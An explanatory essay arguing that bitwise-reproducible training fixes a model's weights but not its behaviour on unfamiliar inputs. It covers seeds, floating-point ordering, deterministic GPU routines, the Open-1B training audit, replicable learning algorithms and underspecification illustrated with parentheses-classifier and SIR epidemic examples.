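# Why bitwise-reproducible training does not remove underspecification

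## Training runs, seeds and held-out tests

Bitwise-reproducible training gives anyone who repeats it from the same declared inputs the same neural network, identical to the last bit. Training is underspecified when many networks fit the data, satisfy the objective and pass the usual tests, but behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Reproducibility does not remove underspecification, though the two are easy to confuse because both concern whether training has a definite result.

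### Models and training runs

A model is a function that takes an input and returns an output. The heart-rhythm classifier that Shkolnikov (2026) describes in *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* takes ten seconds of an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and returns twelve scores, one per rhythm. It computes these scores through a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations that uses 1.83 million adjustable numbers, called weights. With different weights, the same operations give different scores. An architecture specifies the sequence of operations, so it defines a family of functions, and each setting of the weights picks out one of them.

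Training is the search for a good setting. It needs data, which for a classifier means examples paired with correct answers, and it needs a loss, a number that measures how bad an answer is. A common loss for classifiers is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. A model that put 0.9 on the right rhythm incurs a loss of about 0.11, and one that put 0.1 on it incurs about 2.3. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, write the quantity that training tries to make small as

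R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

the expected loss ℓ of the model f on an input X with correct answer Y, where P is the distribution that the training data came from. Nobody can compute that expectation exactly, so training lowers the average loss over the examples at hand, often with an added penalty, for instance on large weights. The average plus any penalties is the objective.

The optimizer is the procedure that lowers the loss. At each step, the computer runs a batch of examples through the model and computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The optimizer then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version, the new weight is w − ηg, where w is the current weight, g is its gradient and η, the learning rate, is a small constant such as 0.0001. After enough steps the developer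 stops training, and the weights at that point make up the trained model.

A training pipeline consists of the data, architecture, objective, optimizer, settings and code used to produce a model, and the test that the finished model has to pass. A training run is one complete execution of a pipeline.

### What a seed controls

A training run involves some arbitrary choices. The weights need starting values, for which small random numbers work well, and the examples need an order. Many runs also use dropout, which switches off a random fraction of the network's units at each step so that the finished network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Computers make these choices with a pseudorandom generator, a procedure that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a long, random-looking sequence. Ahmed and Lofstead (2022) built a small tool, described in *Managing Randomness to Enable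 Reproducible Machine Learning*, that intercepts a program's calls for random numbers and stores the seed so that a different research group can replay the same sequence later.

Which sources of randomness a seed controls depends on the code, and developers sometimes miss one. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of language models that also take images, the seed controlled the initial weights and dropout but not data shuffling. All three seeds in each comparison therefore used the same data order, so the reported spread leaves out variation from that source. This mistake is easy to make because a typical program has several random number generators. The documentation for the software framework PyTorch, *Reproducibility* (2026), gives separate instructions for seeding PyTorch, Python and the numerical library NumPy.

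*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) uses separate seeds for a language model's initial weights and its data order. With five models per condition, the standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both seeds varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights did and 0.0072 when only the data order did. Five models are too few to rank these figures, but the results suggest that either source alone produces most of the spread. *The FID Lottery* (2026) studies image generators, whose training has a third source of randomness, the noise that enters the loss at every step. Varying only the noise reproduced 77% of the spread that came from varying everything, against 67% for the initial weights and 51% for the data order. These shares overlap, so they add up to far more than 100%.

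From here on, "the seed" means the full set of numbers that fix the initial weights, the data order and the other random choices of a run.

### The notation f = T(D, L, s, e)

Fixing the seed does not quite fix the result. A rerun of the fine-tuning notebook in *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) with the same seeds reproduces the data and its split exactly, but need not reproduce every weight bit for bit. The main culprit is rounding. Chips add long lists of numbers in varying orders, and the order affects the last digits. What remains is a dependence on how the computation runs, and it needs a symbol of its own:

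f = T(D, L, s, e).

Training T on data D with objective L, seed s and execution environment e produces the model f. The environment consists of the hardware, the software versions and the settings that determine which low-level routines run. T is the rest of the pipeline, including the architecture, the optimizer and its settings, and is fixed unless stated otherwise.

NVIDIA's *Deterministic Training and Reproducibility*, a guide for its TAO training toolkit, describes separate settings for the seed and for deterministic computation. The seed setting fixes the initial weights and the data order. The other settings make the chip use routines that give the same result every time. Getting identical weights requires both, and even then NVIDIA expects identical results only with the same type and number of chips and the same library versions.

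In a fine-tuning study, *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), training with the default routines was not bitwise repeatable at a fixed seed. Switching the framework to its deterministic mode made training repeatable, but the deterministic run diverged from the default ones within the first steps. Changing e alone, with D, L and s fixed, therefore changed f. *The FID Lottery* examines the size of such differences with a control of 24 retrainings that share all three random sources, so that only execution can vary. It concludes that the spread between seeds comes from the intended random draws and not from numerical noise.

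Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, gives a longer list of what jointly determines a trained model's behavior: the training code, the dataset, the settings and seed values, the random numbers actually drawn, the software toolchain, the hardware, and the resulting weights. Most of these fit easily into the four arguments and T. The random numbers actually drawn are harder to place because they depend on the seed but also, as Hatta notes, on how a cluster schedules its work. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, point out that a CPU, an NVIDIA chip and an Apple chip produce three different sequences from one seed because each has its own generator. The line between s and e is therefore partly a convention, in which s is the number the developer declares and e is everything about the machinery that acts on it.

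### Held-out tests and off-distribution inputs

A low loss on the training examples could mean that the model has only memorized them. Developers therefore set some examples aside at random before training and score the finished model on this held-out test set. Because the held-out examples come from the same distribution P as the training data, a good score supports what D'Amour and colleagues describe as a contract about the model's aggregate performance on future data from P.

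That promise covers only aggregate performance on inputs from P. Aggregate performance is an average, so it can hide failures on rare kinds of input. The held-out set in Shkolnikov's main experiments contains 1,674 recordings of normal rhythm and only 2 of trigeminy, a rare pattern of irregular beats. A model could fail on both trigeminy recordings with almost no loss in overall accuracy. The promise does not cover off-distribution inputs, which are of kinds that the training data contained rarely or not at all. These inputs need not look difficult or strange to a person.

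Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, provide an example small enough to check by hand. They trained 270 small networks to label strings of parentheses as true or false. Two rules could produce the labels:

- Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many opening as closing parentheses.
- Under the nesting rule, a string is true if the parentheses also pair up properly, so that no closing parenthesis comes before its partner.

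Counting parentheses and checking their nesting both classify `(())` as true and `(()` as false. The two rules give the same answer on all of the million training strings and the thousand held-out strings. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on the held-out test, as one would expect whether it counts or checks nesting.

The off-distribution strings in this experiment are the ones on which the rules disagree, such as )(, which has one parenthesis of each type in the wrong order. These strings are no longer than the others and use the same two symbols. Some networks labeled nearly all of them true, consistent with the counting rule, while others labeled most of them false. Among networks with two or three layers, the rule a network followed depended on the seed as well as on settings such as the penalty on large weights.

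Sibling models come from the same pipeline and have equally good held-out scores, but differ in a choice that no requirement fixes. The standard example of such a choice is the seed. Suppose a college trains a model on past applications to predict which applicants will do well. It trains the model twice, with seeds 1 and 2, and the two versions, T(D, L, 1, e) and T(D, L, 2, e), predict equally well on held-out applicants. An applicant with an unusual school record might still get a high score from one version and a middling score from the other. The college has no evidence that favors either version, and the applicant's score depends on which one it installed.

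*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a field experiment in selective college admissions. The researchers took two equally accurate models and randomly assigned which model's score each reviewer saw. This design makes sense only because equally accurate models can give the same applicant different scores.

### From a repeatable run to settled behavior

Some developers now publish records that let outsiders repeat a run. Donaghy and colleagues, who work at the company Gensyn, released the language model Open-1B together with its full pretraining dataset, a saved copy of the model at every hundredth step, the training code, and a tool that replays any single step on an ordinary machine and compares the result with the published one, bit for bit. A reader of such a record may be inclined to take the following step:

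> This run can be repeated to the last bit, so the model's behavior is pinned down.

Hatta argues that nobody can audit a trillion-parameter model by reading it, and that the only available audit is to verify that the claimed inputs produce the claimed outputs. If this is the only check, passing it can understandably seem to show something about how the model will act, even though the output of a training run is a set of weights, not the model's answers to inputs.

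"Pinned down" is ambiguous in a matching way. It can be a claim about which weights come out of the run, or a claim about whether the data and the objective require the behavior that those weights produce:

- **Weights.** Every repeat of T(D, L, s, e) gives the same f.
- **Behavior.** For every other seed s′ whose model does equally well on the held-out test, T(D, L, s′, e) gives the same answers as f on the inputs that matter, including off-distribution ones.

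If the reader means the claim about weights, the inference is sound and close to a tautology. It also extends to behavior in a limited sense, because identical weights compute the same function, apart from rounding differences when the model runs. But the claim about behavior compares f with its siblings, and a rerun with the original seed never produces a sibling. Testing that claim requires training models with new seeds and trying them on unfamiliar inputs.

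Developers of reproducible training tend not to claim that it removes underspecification. NVIDIA recommends it for debugging, for regression testing (checking that a code change has not broken anything) and for comparing experiments. Donaghy and colleagues say that their audit guarantees the model was "trained exactly as declared". They add that it does not eliminate biases, but say it lets an auditor be certain which biases may be present. That seems fair if it means biases that the disclosed data could have introduced, but the auditor would still have to test which of them the trained model actually has.

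Ahmed and Lofstead call the management of random numbers "one way to ensure that models are trustworthy". In context, they mostly mean scientific trust, that is, confidence that another group could regenerate the model.

Shkolnikov comes closest to this inference but does not state it outright. Classifiers trained with identical code but different seeds had similar overall scores and failed on different rare rhythms, and the paper responds by making training bit-identical. Shkolnikov argues that merely fixing a seed makes the randomness repeatable but does not "eliminate the seed dependence itself". The paper proposes removing the seed by computing the initial weights from a formula and ordering the data by a fixed schedule, so that s drops out of T(D, L, s, e). But the formula is also a choice. Shkolnikov tried four families of starting weights, including cosine waves and patterns of plus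 and minus ones, and found no significant difference in their average performance. A developer who picks the cosines will get the same weights on every rerun, even though nothing in D or L favored the cosines.

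## What bitwise-reproducible training is and how it is achieved

The e in f = T(D, L, s, e) is needed because computers round, and the rounding error depends on the order of the operations. With exact arithmetic, the data, the objective and the seed would determine the weights, regardless of which chip did the sums or which part of the chip finished first. Engineers make training bitwise-reproducible by finding each point where the hardware or the software can vary the order or the rounding, and fixing the choice.

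### Rounding and the order of a sum

Neural networks store most of their numbers in floating point, which works like scientific notation with a limited number of digits. A machine that keeps three digits can store 1,230 and 23.4 exactly, but it rounds their sum, 1,253.4, to 1,250 and loses 3.4. The format can hold both very large and very small values, but it can lose small amounts when they are added to large ones.

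Each addition rounds before the next one starts, so grouping matters. An article by an AI company, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, has this example:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

Standard 64-bit floating-point numbers near 10²⁰ are 16,384 apart, so 10²⁰ plus 0.1 rounds back to 10²⁰, and subtracting 10²⁰ then gives 0. Cancelling the two large numbers before adding 0.1 gives 0.1. In exact arithmetic, the result is 0.1 in either order.

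Thinking Machines also added the numbers 1, 0.01, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹⁰ and their negatives, which sum to exactly zero, in 10,000 random orders. The totals took 102 different values, the largest about 8 × 10⁻¹⁷. Longer sums vary more. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, found that reordering a million random numbers changed their total by a few times 10⁻¹³. Such differences rarely matter in a single sum, but each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so over thousands of steps a difference in the last digit can grow into a different model.

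### Sources of nondeterminism and their fixes

Training consists largely of sums. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum, and so is each gradient accumulated over a batch. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most training, splits these sums across thousands of small processors. A fast way to combine the partial results is an atomic add, in which each processor adds its share to a common total as soon as it finishes. The hardware guarantees that every share is added, but not in what order. The order can also vary on ordinary processors (CPUs). When Shanmugavelu and colleagues ran one parallel sum ten times on a CPU, they got five different totals, which disagreed from the sixteenth digit on. With a fixed order, all ten runs gave the same total.

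The fix is to decide the order in advance without giving up too much speed. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, do this for matrix multiplication, where each entry of the result is

C_ij = Σ_k A_ik B_kj.

The entries do not depend on one another, so the GPU can compute many of them at once and in any order. Only the additions over k within an entry have to follow a fixed sequence. This usually leaves plenty of parallel work. In *RepDL*, Xie, Zhang and Chen (2025) count 802,816 independent sums for one image in several layers of a standard image classifier, while the GPU they consider has 6,912 cores.

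When there are too few independent sums to keep the chip busy, its processors can share the work of each sum by adding in a fixed tree order. They add neighboring numbers in pairs, then add the pairs' totals in pairs, and so on. Adding n numbers takes n − 1 additions in any order, but a balanced tree finishes in about log₂ n rounds, or about 20 for a million numbers. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* that this fixed order gives up no parallelism in theory. They brought 19 of 27 GPU routines within 10% of their speed when the order is free.

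Another approach is to avoid rounding during the sum by using integers, which add up to the same total in any order. Yang and colleagues describe a 2,098-bit accumulator that can hold any sum of 64-bit floating-point numbers exactly, but methods of this type take several times as much computation. Open-1B, the language model that Gensyn released with its full training record, uses a faster version in one place, where it accumulates a gradient in 64-bit fixed-point numbers.

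Software libraries can also change the order of sums from run to run. Xie and colleagues note that cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network operations, may time several implementations of an operation as the program starts and use the fastest. If a different one is fastest in the next run, the sums run in a different order. Using a single implementation for each operation prevents this.

Results also depend on how a processor computes a × b + c. Many processors can use either one fused instruction that rounds once, or a multiplication and an addition that each round. Suppose again that the machine keeps three digits, and take 1.23 × 1.11 − 1.36. The exact product is 1.3653. The fused instruction subtracts 1.36 from that and returns 0.0053. With separate steps, the machine first rounds the product to 1.37 and then returns 0.01. This example is extreme because the two terms nearly cancel,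 and the usual difference is one unit in the last digit. Compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, fuse on some machines and not on others. RepOps, the library of reproducible operations that Gensyn built for Verde and later for Open-1B, now disables fusing everywhere. RepDL, the Microsoft Research library that Xie and colleagues describe, fuses wherever it can, because the fused instruction is faster and more precise. Either convention works, but they give different bits, so two reproducible libraries need not agree with each other.

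Chips must also handle numbers very close to zero in the same way. 32-bit floating point stores numbers closer to zero than roughly 10⁻³⁸ with reduced precision. Apple's GPUs replace these numbers with zero, while ordinary processors and NVIDIA GPUs keep them by default. RepOps sets them to zero on every chip. Donaghy and colleagues infer a general rule that machines can only produce identical results if the more capable ones match the behavior of the least capable one.

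Division and functions such as the logarithm can also give different results on different systems. To average gradients from six machines, a CPU divides by 6, whereas NVIDIA's software multiplies by a precomputed 1/6. The answers can differ in the last digit unless the divisor is a power of two, so RepOps always multiplies. Results for the logarithm differ between the GNU and Intel mathematical libraries. RepDL returns the representable number closest to the true value, so only one result is acceptable.

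Random numbers can also differ between types of chip, because each type has its own generator. Even on a single GPU, the number that a given weight receives can depend on how the chip divided the work. An ordinary generator keeps a running state, so each draw depends on the draws before it. RepOps instead uses a counter-based generator, which computes the random number at position i directly from the seed and i. Any chip can then compute the value at position 5,000 without generating the earlier ones, and all chips get the same value.

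The order of the training data often depends on the size of the cluster. In a typical setup, each GPU has its own loader and random generator, so going from 48 GPUs to 24 changes which examples share a batch. Donaghy and colleagues define the order before dividing the work among GPUs. One random generator chooses the source of the next document, such as web pages, code or mathematics. Another shuffles the files within each source, and a third shuffles the documents within each file. The seeds of all three are fixed for the run. The program joins the documents into one stream and cuts it into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens, the word fragments that language models read. With R GPUs, GPU r loads window m if dividing m by R leaves remainder r. Changing the number of GPUs changes which GPU loads a window, but not the window's contents or the training step that uses it.

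Finally, the GPUs have to add their gradients together over a network. NVIDIA's communication library chooses the order of that sum based on the cluster's layout. When Donaghy and colleagues added the same gradients on a single device, they matched the library's result to about one part in 10¹¹, but not bit for bit, so they replaced the library's method with their own. Within a machine, the GPUs first exchange their pieces without doing any arithmetic, and each GPU then adds what it received in a fixed order. Between machines, the totals combine in pairs, as in the tree above. This took 1.13 times as long as NVIDIA's method on two machines and 3.54 times as long on six, partly because six is not a power of two and the leftover pair needs extra rounds.

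### Repeatability on one machine and identity across hardware

A run is repeatable if the same machine with the same software returns the same bits every time. It is bit-identical across hardware if a different type of chip also returns those bits. Donaghy and colleagues call the first property determinism and the second reproducibility, and stress that a run can be deterministic without being reproducible.

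Deterministic modes in training frameworks are designed to make results repeatable on one machine. PyTorch's mode uses deterministic routines where they exist and stops with an error where they don't. It guarantees identical results only for one release on one platform. Intel's oneMKL, a mathematics library for CPUs, has a comparable setting. According to Yang and colleagues, its results stay identical only if the program, instruction set and number of threads don't change, and Intel warns that fixing the instruction set can more than halve the speed.

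Two routines for the same operation can each be repeatable and still give different results, because each does its arithmetic in its own fixed order. NVIDIA does not fully publish the order used by its matrix library, cuBLAS. Yang and colleagues inferred it from experiments and wrote routines that match cuBLAS bit for bit on three recent NVIDIA chips, except for a bug they found in cuBLAS. Separate libraries can therefore agree exactly, but someone has to work out the arithmetic of one and copy it into the other.

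*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its open-weight model, describes routines meant to make training reproducible and to keep pre-training, later fine-tuning and deployment bitwise consistent. The report attributes nondeterminism mainly to atomic adds in the backward pass, the part of training that computes gradients. In the attention layers, each group of cores now adds into its own buffer, and a separate step sums the buffers in a fixed order. Similar measures cover the layers that route tokens to specialized subnetworks, where several GPUs used to contend for positions when writing to one buffer.

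DeepSeek gives practical reasons for bitwise reproducibility. If the loss suddenly jumps, engineers can repeat the run, get the same jump and look for its cause. In its section on these routines, DeepSeek calls the overhead minimal but gives no overall figure, and it does not claim that the bits would match on another type of chip. Elsewhere in the report, DeepSeek describes saving bandwidth by rounding some gradients up or down at random before GPUs exchange them. Those random choices would also have to repeat for the whole run to be reproducible. Donaghy and colleagues avoided random rounding in Open-1B. It is the usual remedy for instability in low-precision training, but it would have required a counter-based generator inside the optimizer.

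RepDL and Verde aim to produce identical results on different hardware. RepDL provides replacements for PyTorch's operations, and these return the same bits on different CPUs and GPUs. It supports only 32-bit numbers, and Xie and colleagues report a mild slowdown.

Verde is a method for checking work that a client has paid others to do. The client gives the same training job to two providers. If their final weights differ, a referee with little computing power finds out who is wrong:

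1. Both providers send hashes of saved states from their runs. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the data changes.
2. The referee finds the earliest saved state on which they disagree, and the providers rerun the stretch before it and save states more often. They repeat this until the dispute comes down to a single training step.
3. The providers send hashes for every operation within that step, and the referee finds the earliest operation on which they disagree.
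4. If the providers claim different outputs for the same inputs, the referee recomputes that one operation.

With 20 saved states per round, the providers repeat less than 6% of the original training. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model. The method depends on bit-identity, because honest providers with different GPUs would otherwise get different results and one of them would appear to be cheating. It also needs at least one honest provider, because the referee can't detect a wrong answer if all the providers submit the same one.

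Arun and colleagues measured how much the first version of RepOps slowed the training of a language model with a billion parameters. On a GPU with 40 GB of memory, training took 67% longer than with ordinary routines. On an older GPU with 16 GB, it took 374% longer. That version worked in 32-bit precision and on one GPU at a time.

### Randomness in a language model's answers

A chatbot can give two different answers to the same question even if its training was bitwise reproducible, because the difference arises after training. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the program that runs it usually draws one at random, which does not change the weights. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token.

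Hosted models can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines traced this to batching. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch affects how the GPU splits its sums. The same batch of requests would get the same answers again, but users can't control which other requests are batched with theirs.

Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in image-generating models in *Reproducible by Seed?*. One model, Emu3.5, builds an image token by token, and in their tests it always chose the most probable token, so no random sampling was involved. They generated 100 images one at a time, then the same 100 in batches, and repeated both runs. Each run matched its own repeat exactly, but none of the batched images matched the image generated alone from the same prompt. Another model, Janus-Pro, produced no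 identical images across two types of NVIDIA GPU. The weights were the same in every comparison.

A model with identical weights can still give different answers to the same prompt, so varying answers are not evidence that its training run was nondeterministic. Making answers reproducible requires separate controls, such as routines whose results do not depend on the batch size, which DeepSeek also built.

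### Open-1B

Open-1B, which Donaghy and colleagues released in September 2026, combines most of these fixes in one large run. The model has 1.61 billion parameters and trained on 400 billion tokens with a single seed, 42, using 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs in six machines. Training took 80,957 steps and 27.8 days. Engineering problems split the run into seven segments, each starting from the latest saved state. After a restart, the team compared the hashes of the repeated steps with those from the previous segment.

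At every step, the system computes a hash of the data batches, weights, gradients and optimizer state. An auditor can replay any step on a consumer GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary CPU. The audit program computes the gradient for each of the 48 GPUs' shares of the data in turn, adding it to a running total in the order the cluster used. It then updates the weights, and the resulting hash should match the published one.

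The order of the sums depends on how many GPUs the cluster had, how they were grouped into machines and how many small batches each GPU processed, so the program needs all three to reproduce the run. The auditor does not need the original hardware, but the developer must still declare its layout along with the other inputs.

Replaying the whole run on one device is not realistic. The original run used 48 GPUs for 27.8 days, or about 3.7 years on a single H100. Donaghy and colleagues therefore propose that many auditors each check a few steps. Together the auditors would have to cover every step, because a developer could tamper with the weights at any step that nobody checks. The researchers note that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular trigger sets off.

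The reproducible routines were several times slower than optimized PyTorch. The team ran both on the same architecture, data and batch size:

| Machines (8 GPUs each) | Optimized PyTorch, tokens per second | Open-1B's routines, tokens per second | PyTorch's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288,000 | 42,100 | 6.8× |
| 2 | 534,000 | 82,700 | 6.5× |
| 4 | 923,000 | 159,700 | 5.8× |
| 6 | 1,136,000 | 217,500 | 5.2× |

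The gap narrows mostly because PyTorch loses more speed as the cluster grows. The machines communicated over a slow network, and a faster program spends a larger share of its time waiting for the network. The figures also exclude hashing, which took about six seconds per step and was on throughout the real run. With hashing, Open-1B's speed on six machines falls to 169,400 tokens per second, which makes PyTorch about 6.7 times as fast. Donaghy and colleagues attribute the hashing time to auditing rather than reproducibility, which is fair, since the run would have produced the same weights without it. They expect to remove most of that time by computing the hash on the GPU.

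The extra computing time also affected how Open-1B was trained. In 16-bit floating point, a common format for training, the reproducible routines were 12.2 times slower than PyTorch on one machine. The team therefore did most of the matrix arithmetic with 8-bit integers, and the loss at the end of training differed by about 0.2 from that of a 16-bit PyTorch version. Open-1B was also trained on a tenth of the data used for OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and it averages 25.4 on a set of standard benchmarks, against 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B.

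It is hard to tell how much of the fivefold slowdown is inherent. The 10% that Yang and colleagues report is for individual routines on one vendor's GPUs, and the 67% for the first RepOps is for a whole model on one GPU. Open-1B has to get the same bits from three families of hardware and from the network, so its slowdown should be larger. But it is an early system, and its developers say it can be optimized further.

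Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that the audit does not eliminate biases, but they argue that it can expose backdoors planted with undisclosed data. A backdoor in the disclosed data would pass the audit, because the replay would process the poisoned documents as the original run did and reach the same weights. Somebody would still have to find those documents among 450 billion tokens.

An exact replay also repeats software bugs. During development, the team noticed its gradients slowly growing and traced this to a bug in its own attention code, which returned zero for one set of gradients. The bug did not break determinism, so an audit with the same code would have reproduced it bit for bit.

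### Replicable learning algorithms

In bitwise-reproducible training, the repeat uses the same data. Computer scientists have also studied a more demanding property, which allows the data to change. Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Learning*, consider an algorithm A that receives a random sample S of examples and a string r of random bits, which serves as its seed. For a small number ρ, the algorithm has the property if

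Pr[A(S₁; r) = A(S₂; r)] ≥ 1 − ρ,

where S₁ and S₂ are two fresh samples from the same distribution and the probability is over both samples and r. Two teams that each collect their own data but share their random bits will then almost always end up with exactly the same model. The paper calls such algorithms reproducible. A later footnote in it switches to "replicable", which avoids confusion with bitwise reproducibility.

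Different samples give different estimates, but two teams can usually report the same value if they round their estimates at a random place that they share. Suppose that they estimate what fraction of emails are spam, and get 0.4987 and 0.5012. They use shared random bits to place a grid with cells 0.05 wide, and each team reports the midpoint of the cell that contains its estimate. If the cell runs from 0.48 to 0.53, both report 0.505. They disagree only if a cell boundary falls between the two estimates, which has a probability of 0.0025 / 0.05, or 5%.

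Lowering that probability to 1% requires the estimates to be five times closer together. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so each team needs 25 times as many emails. Impagliazzo and colleagues prove that this is nearly optimal for such estimates, as the amount of data has to grow in proportion to 1/ρ². They also give a replicable algorithm for halfspaces, which are classifiers that separate two classes with a flat boundary. Halving the gap between the classes multiplies their bound on the data the algorithm needs by about 350.

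The replicability guarantee is stronger than bit-identity in one respect, because it still holds when the training data changes, but it is weaker in others. It holds with high probability, not with certainty, and only when both samples come from the same distribution. Impagliazzo and colleagues note the second limit when they compare replicability with differential privacy, a standard for protecting individuals' data that must hold for any training set. Replicability also implies that a model that does well on its sample will do well on new data, but only if the new data comes from that same distribution.

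The definition also allows different random bits to give different answers. If the grid boundaries in the spam example had been at 0.46 and 0.51, both teams would have reported 0.485 instead of 0.505. Both values are within the method's guaranteed accuracy, and the shared random bits determine which one the teams report. Pseudodeterminism, which Impagliazzo and colleagues drew on for their definition, requires an algorithm to return the same output for the same input whatever its random bits are.

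### What the guarantee covers

In ordinary training, the weights depend on the order in which processors finish as well as on the inputs that a developer writes down. T is therefore strictly a function only if e includes processor timings, which nobody records.

A deterministic mode removes the timings. T then depends on D, L, s and an environment that the developer can declare. Reproducibility across hardware also removes the type of chip. For any two supported environments e and e′ it guarantees that

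T(D, L, s, e) = T(D, L, s, e′)

to the last bit. What the developer still has to declare is the data and the rule that orders it, the objective, the seed, and everything inside T, which includes the code, the library that fixes the arithmetic and the layout that fixes how gradients add up. Keeping that list complete is a matter of configuration control, the practice of recording exactly which items make up a product. If the list is complete and the routines keep to their conventions, T is a function of its declared inputs in the strict mathematical sense, and each set of declared inputs has exactly one f.

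## What underspecification is

When training is bitwise reproducible, the same declared inputs always produce the same model. Training is still underspecified if other models fit the same data and pass the same held-out test, and the developer would therefore have accepted any of them instead.

### The definition

D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models with equally strong held-out performance. In the journal version, from 2022, D'Amour and colleagues make two points explicit: the pipeline includes validation as well as training, and the models have to be distinct. They write F* for the set of near-optimal models that the pipeline could return. Spelled out, a model f belongs to F* if the pipeline could return it and

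R_P(f) ≤ R_min + ε.

Here R_P(f) is the expected loss on the training distribution, R_min is the lowest expected loss the architecture can reach, and ε is a difference in loss small enough for the developer to treat as a tie. The pipeline is underspecified if F* has many distinct members.

Some tolerance is unavoidable because a held-out test only estimates R_P. A model with 90% accuracy on 10,000 held-out examples would typically score about 0.3 percentage points higher or lower on a fresh set of the same size. A developer who sees scores of 90.0% and 90.2% therefore has little reason to prefer the second model.

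"Distinct" models must compute different functions. Swapping two units in the same layer of a network, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but leaves every output the same (apart from rounding). A large network has an enormous number of these harmless rearrangements.

### When it matters

D'Amour and colleagues compare underspecification to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations. For example, x + y = 10 has infinitely many solutions, including (4, 6) and (9, 1). They all give 20 for 2x + 2y, but they give different values of x, so finding x requires a second, independent equation.

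F* is similarly harmless if its members agree on every input that someone cares about. Networks that count parentheses and networks that check nesting are interchangeable in a program that only receives strings like the training strings. But )( is an ordinary typing mistake in computer code, and whether a code-checking program catches it depends on which network the developer got.

D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, describe underspecification as the gap between the requirements developers have in mind and those the pipeline enforces. A hospital may want its eye-scan classifier to work on the next camera it buys, but if all the held-out scans come from the current camera, nothing in the pipeline enforces that requirement. The classifier may still meet it, but D'Amour and Heller point out that this can depend on arbitrary choices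 such as the seed. Their experiments with a new type of camera support this.

A developer can enforce such a requirement by adding a stress test, which uses inputs chosen to differ from the training data in a stated way. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formalizes the smallest stress test that decides between two candidates. The single string )( is enough to decide between the counting rule and the nesting rule.

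### An epidemic with two unknowns

D'Amour and colleagues also give an example with only two adjustable numbers, which makes it possible to write down members of F*. The SIR model of an epidemic divides a population into susceptible, infected and removed people, where the removed have either recovered with immunity or died. Its first parameter, β, is the number of people that one infected person infects per day while everyone else is still susceptible. The second, D, is the average number of days that a person stays infectious. (This D is a duration, not the data in T(D, L, s, e).) If S and I are the susceptible and infected shares of the population, then

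dI/dt = βSI − I/D.

The first term counts new infections and the second counts removals. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so S is close to 1 and the equation becomes

dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) I.

Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average time a person stays infectious. Counts of infected people from the first weeks can determine that difference, but not β and D separately. Suppose infections grow at 0.2 a day, doubling about every three and a half days. A disease that spreads slowly and lasts ten days fits those counts, and so does one that spreads fast and lasts half a day.

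The later course of the epidemic depends on R₀ = βD, the number of people that one infected person infects over the whole illness in a fully susceptible population. Faris (2021), in *The SIR model of an epidemic*, derives the peak. Infections stop growing when each infected person infects exactly one other, which happens when S has fallen to 1/R₀. If the outbreak started with very few cases, the infected share at any moment is 1 − S + (ln S)/R₀. Putting S = 1/R₀ into this expression gives

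peak infected share = 1 − (1 + ln R₀)/R₀.

Three pairs that all grow at 0.2 a day give very different epidemics:

| β (per day) | D (days) | R₀ | Peak infected share | Share infected by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 3 | 30% | 94% |
| 0.4 | 5 | 2 | 15% | 80% |
| 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.4% | 18% |

In a city of a million people, that is about 300,000, 153,000 or 4,300 people infected at the same time. Any of the pairs would give nearly the same forecast for next week, so the underspecification is harmless for that purpose, but not for a decision about hospital beds.

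The pairs' growth rates eventually diverge, because the exact rate is βS − 1/D and S falls. By the time 1% of the city has caught the disease, the rates are 0.197, 0.196 and 0.178 a day. Ordinary reporting errors would hide the difference between the first two, even though one peak is twice as high as the other.

The pair a developer gets depends on where the fitting procedure starts. D'Amour and colleagues show that different starting distributions produce different distributions of forecasts. The growth rate rises by 1 for each unit of β but only by 1/D² for each unit of D, which is 1/100 when D is 10. Gradient descent on a loss that depends only on the growth rate therefore adjusts β and barely moves D. Starting from β = 0.5, it ends very near (0.3, 10) if D starts at 10 and very near (0.4, 5) if D starts at 5. The loss is equally low at both points, and the forecast uses essentially the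 same duration that the developer entered at the start.

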